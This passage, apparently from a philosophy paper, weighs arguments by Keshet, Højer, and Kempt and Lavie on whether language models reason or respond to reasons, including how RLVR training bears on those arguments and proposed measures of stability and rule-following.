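Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that any of this amounts to responding to reasons. He argues that moral responsibility requires commitments, which require states that mean something to the system itself and actions it regards as its own. A thermometer that displays 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet thinks language models are similar, and that picking tokens at random from a probability distribution is not choosing. He extends this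 to reasoning models, arguing that they select between possible answers by likelihood, consistency or external scores, without recognising any reasons as reasons.

Keshet's argument needs more than the fact that randomness isn't choice. He accepts that responding to reasons could be enough for control if the agent also regarded its actions as its own, but he claims that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern a language model's behaviour. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, these need not be alternatives, since a mechanism made of learned correlations might be receptive and reactive to reasons, as might one made of neurons.

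Keshet's description of training also leaves out RLVR. He writes that models learn to predict text one token at a time from the correct previous tokens, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is a fair description of pretraining, but RLVR trains the model on outputs it has sampled itself. Keshet could correct the description and keep his conclusion, because he also thinks that the model's states have no meaning for the model. But he would lose one of his grounds for thinking that only regularities in text shape what the model does.

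Part of his case could be tested. He points out that a model might assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises, and in another write a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers could show the model both statements and check whether it revises one, and whether the revision affects its later answers. If it did, that would count against the claim that it can't reconcile them. It would not show that the statements mean anything *to* the model, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would.

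Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token using only the text in its context window, so one can describe it as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Højer argues that anything resembling logic in its outputs is therefore a regularity learned from data. But a computer with finite memory running a proof checker also fits this description and follows logical rules exactly, so the description is too general to show that a system doesn't reason.

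Højer also partly relies on the inference that Millière and Buckner warn against, since he stresses that training optimises a model to predict likely text and does not enforce logic. RLVR changes the objective so that invalid steps often reduce the reward. The earlier experiments show that this still doesn't enforce logic, but the argument from the training objective needs restating for these models.

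His most useful contribution is a pair of measures. Let x be a prompt and t(x) a version of it changed in a way that preserves its logic, such as by reordering the premises. The model is stable to within ε if

distance between its predictions for x and t(x) ≤ ε

and it follows a rule of inference to within δ if, whenever y follows from x by that rule,

probability of y given x ≥ 1 − δ

For example, if a model gives the correct conclusion a probability of at least 0.97 in every case, δ is 0.03. Researchers could calculate both numbers before and after RLVR. Højer insists, however, that even good results would show only that the model's predictions are stable, which would mean that no score is evidence of reasoning.

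At the other extreme, Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model can reason by imitating the way people think aloud. They treat reasoning as more like addition, where a simulation produces a real sum, than like a storm, where a simulation makes nothing wet. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this ability can be purely behavioural. They consider understanding useful but optional, since people also use methods whose principles they don't fully grasp, and most people don't reason like Aristotle or Newton.

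They concede that such reasoning is brittle, because the models lack common sense and a connection to the world. A larger problem is that their definition is too broad for the present question. The pupil who strikes out digits solves a problem by her own intellectual capacity, so she may well be reasoning, but she isn't responding to the fact that makes 16/64 equal to 1/4. So we can accept that simulated reasoning is reasoning and still ask whether it follows good reasons.

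Kempt and Lavie also claim that models build on their own written steps, notice errors and correct them, which experiments can test. On one puzzle, a trace consisting of the words "reasoning process here" is evidence against this claim, but the growing dependence on the trace in difficult mathematics supports it. Such evidence could change how widely their account applies, but not their definition of reasoning.

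No test result could refute the strictest denials, on which reasoning requires meaning for the system itself, or requires the system to take its premises to support its conclusion in a sense that makes no difference to behaviour or internal processing. That standard would be hard to apply to other people. It would also put the base model and the RLVR-trained model in the same category, since both would lack what it requires. Someone who accepts it would still need another way to describe what has changed when a model, after training, gives up a conclusion because one of its premises has been removed.
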